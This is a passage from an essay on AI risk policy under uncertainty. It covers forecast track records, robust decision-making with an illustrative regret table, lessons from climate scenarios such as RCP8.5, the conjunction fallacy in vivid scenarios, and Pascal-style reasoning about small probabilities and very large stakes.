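Track records don't solve the problem, because a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without anyone being able to prove it. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

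Their other objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and they think a guess about extinction doesn't qualify.

These arguments concern extinction, and they apply to some estimates of an intelligence explosion more than others. They are weaker against estimates for a broad software explosion, because researchers have at least some data on the returns to research and on the pace of progress inside one company. The disputed odds are also mostly between 8 and 80 percent, so forecasters don't need to distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in a million. The arguments are much stronger against estimates for foom, which come from multiplying several guesses about rare events.

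A reader of the essay pointed out that the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can forecast the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that.

*AI as Normal Technology* favors resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. It lists "no regret" policies that should help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harmful incidents. A 2026 essay by the same authors, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds examples. Governments could pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and companies could screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully. Restricting the release of powerful models, by contrast, would gain a few months at most, because freely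 available models are only months behind the best ones. The essay acknowledges that American governments have so far invested little in resilience, since it requires many agencies to cooperate.

### Actions that hold up in every future

Robust decision-making turns this preference into a method. Researchers at RAND developed it for problems where the parties can't agree on the odds. Analysts list candidate actions, use a computer to simulate how each performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, and look for the conditions under which each fails. They then revise the actions, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends the method for AI, arguing that plans built on contested forecasts lead to either gridlock or overconfidence.

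One common measure is *regret*, the difference between what an action achieves in a given future and what the best available action would have achieved there. A cautious planner chooses the action whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. The payoffs and odds below are invented.

| Action | Explosion (20%) | Gradual acceleration (50%) | Steady progress (30%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
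|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain workers and revise rules industry by industry | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Create powers to pause automated research | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 8 |
| Fund government testing of AI systems | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 4 |

A planner who maximises expected value chooses retraining, because it does best in the two most likely futures. But retraining achieves nothing in an explosion, where the pause powers would have done 10 units of good, so its largest regret is 10. The robust planner chooses testing, which is not the best action in any future but is never more than 4 units behind the best.

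The robust choice gives up 1.4 units of expected value, about a fifth of what retraining would achieve. Accepting that loss may be reasonable to avoid a bad outcome, much like paying an insurance premium. Other tests of robustness, such as doing tolerably well in as many futures as possible, can lead to different actions.

### The odds hidden in a robust choice

Testing would also have the highest expected value if the chance of an explosion were between about 35 and 50 percent and the other two futures kept their relative odds. A planner who chooses testing is therefore acting as if an explosion were that likely, even if they refuse to state a probability. Knowing this range is useful because officials can ask whether the chance of an explosion is above or below 35 percent, which is easier than forecasting it precisely.

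Which futures are on the list matters even more. If the planner drops an explosion as implausible, retraining has no regret in either remaining future and becomes the robust choice. If an explosion stays on the list with a probability of 1 percent, the robust planner still chooses testing and gives up more than a third of the expected value. A scenario thus counts fully or not at all, depending on whether someone judged it plausible, and that judgement is itself a rough estimate of likelihood with only two possible values.

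Climate research shows how much can depend on which scenarios planners include. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published models of the economy, the climate and the damage from warming into 100 possible futures. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. When they gave all 100 futures equal odds and maximised expected welfare, the best policy reached net zero nearly thirty years later.

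Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused a maximum regret about fifteen times as large as emitting that much too little, mostly because of futures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Rennels and colleagues expect that their results would change most with better knowledge of which emissions paths and damage estimates are plausible. Their method avoids assigning odds to the models, but its results depend heavily on which models people choose to include.

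For some choices, no option works well in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing AI models openly would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Keeping powerful models in few hands has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They think compromise is unlikely to work, and recommend cautiously promoting openness for now while preparing to change course. This is sensible advice for someone who considers an explosion improbable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* traces the disagreement to this judgment, and expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. Both sides could support whistleblower protection, but they would still need to estimate the odds of an explosion to decide what to do about open models.

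Planners face the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they divide a budget. A government can fund testing, virus defences and retraining, but a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the others. Knowing that each measure helps in every future isn't enough to decide how much money each should get.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a middle way in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what Lohn calls the *Belief* in a star is one in six. As many as four sides could have stars, so its *Plausibility* is four in six. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, based on the visible sides, but that answer would hide how much they didn't know.

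Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent for different reasons. One has strong evidence on both sides, and the other has almost no evidence and has chosen a compromise figure. Asking for Belief and Plausibility would distinguish them and show a planner where more research might help, but these measures would not settle how to divide a budget. A funder who learns that the chance of an explosion lies between 10 and 70 percent must still either wait or spend the money as if the chance were some number in that range. Sandberg's simulation would favour an even split if the estimates were pure noise, but the evidence on AI progress is better than that.

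### What happened to climate scenarios without odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published forty scenarios of future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. The panel's projections for 2100 ranged from 1.4 to 5.8 degrees of warming, and Schneider argued that officials could not tell how worried to be without some idea of the odds, and that if the experts would not estimate them, people who knew less would.

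Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. Scientists can estimate the probability of a physical event from repeated observations, but they have no such observations for the politics and technology of the next century. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that expert guesses would only disguise the uncertainty.

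Schneider's prediction has held up well. A later high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, came with the statement that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to it. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, RCP8.5's developers meant it to represent the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. That percentile was its rank among published scenarios, not the probability that it would happen. Many researchers and journalists still came to describe it as "business as usual", the path the world would follow if nothing changed.

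Hausfather and Peters (2020), in their comment *Emissions*, asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They labelled the equivalent newer scenario "highly unlikely" in a chart that the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) reproduced. Scientific American reported concern that unrealistic scenarios could make climate targets look harder to reach than they are. Mann (2020) disputed the comment in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, contrasting Hausfather's earlier estimate of about 3 degrees for business as usual with the 3 to 5 degrees that scientists typically cited.

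In this episode, leaving out the odds did not keep people from assuming them. Publishing odds in 2000 might not have prevented the confusion either, since readers can ignore stated odds as easily as a disclaimer. Readers may also take a detailed story about foom for a forecast unless they see a probability beside it. Grübler and Nakicenovic were also right that such probabilities depend on choices, and a forecaster can allow for this by giving separate odds for different policies.

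### A good story can seem too likely

Planners who work from scenarios may also overestimate how likely those scenarios are. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn that detailed, vivid stories about AI feel more probable because their events fit together and match what readers already believe. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. But each added event can only lower the probability of the whole story. If a story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance given those before it, the story has a 33 percent chance. With ten such events, the chance falls to 11 percent.

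Suppose a scenario describes a laboratory that automates its research in 2027, a foreign government that steals the resulting model, and negotiations that then collapse. The theft and negotiations make the story easier to imagine, but an explosion could happen without either. Planners should therefore attach odds to the broad trajectory and use the story to search for weaknesses in their plans. Critics can also err by dismissing the whole trajectory because one detailed story is far-fetched.

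Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. Montgomery and Nelson cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal officials. They also describe how scenarios can distort planning. In 1960, 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Planning for it encouraged governments to keep missiles on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. A government that prepared only for a sudden intelligence explosion might similarly concentrate AI in one secret project, and so create the kind of lead it feared.

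### Tiny odds and enormous stakes

Multiplying probability by stakes can also mislead planners when the stakes are enormous. The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness should outweigh any earthly sacrifice that believing in God requires. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that killed everyone alive would mean about 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify drastic measures. If we also count all the people who might live in the future, almost any probability can seem large enough to justify them.

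Suppose gradual acceleration has a 40 percent chance and 800 units at stake, for a product of 320. Someone proposes another scenario with a one in a million chance and a billion units at stake. Its product is 1,000, so it ranks first. If its true probability were one in a billion, its product would be 1, and planners could not discover the mistake from any track record.

Dropping the probabilities would make this worse, because a planner who ranked scenarios by consequences alone would always begin with the most extreme. Montgomery and Nelson cite the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials were to treat a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty. They blame it for the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes. Treating a small chance as zero can be as dangerous. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might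 use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely.

A planner can guard against both errors by asking what a specific action would change. For most one-in-a-million scenarios, nobody can say whether a given action would help or do harm, so even enormous stakes count for little in the decision. The planner can also check whether a scenario's rank depends on one enormous figure that nobody can test.

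A 2 or 3 percent chance of foom is not a case of this kind, since people routinely insure their houses against less likely fires. The earlier division of effort under logarithmic returns gave foom only 6 percent. It would have given foom more than 98 percent if foom's stakes had been a thousand times as large.
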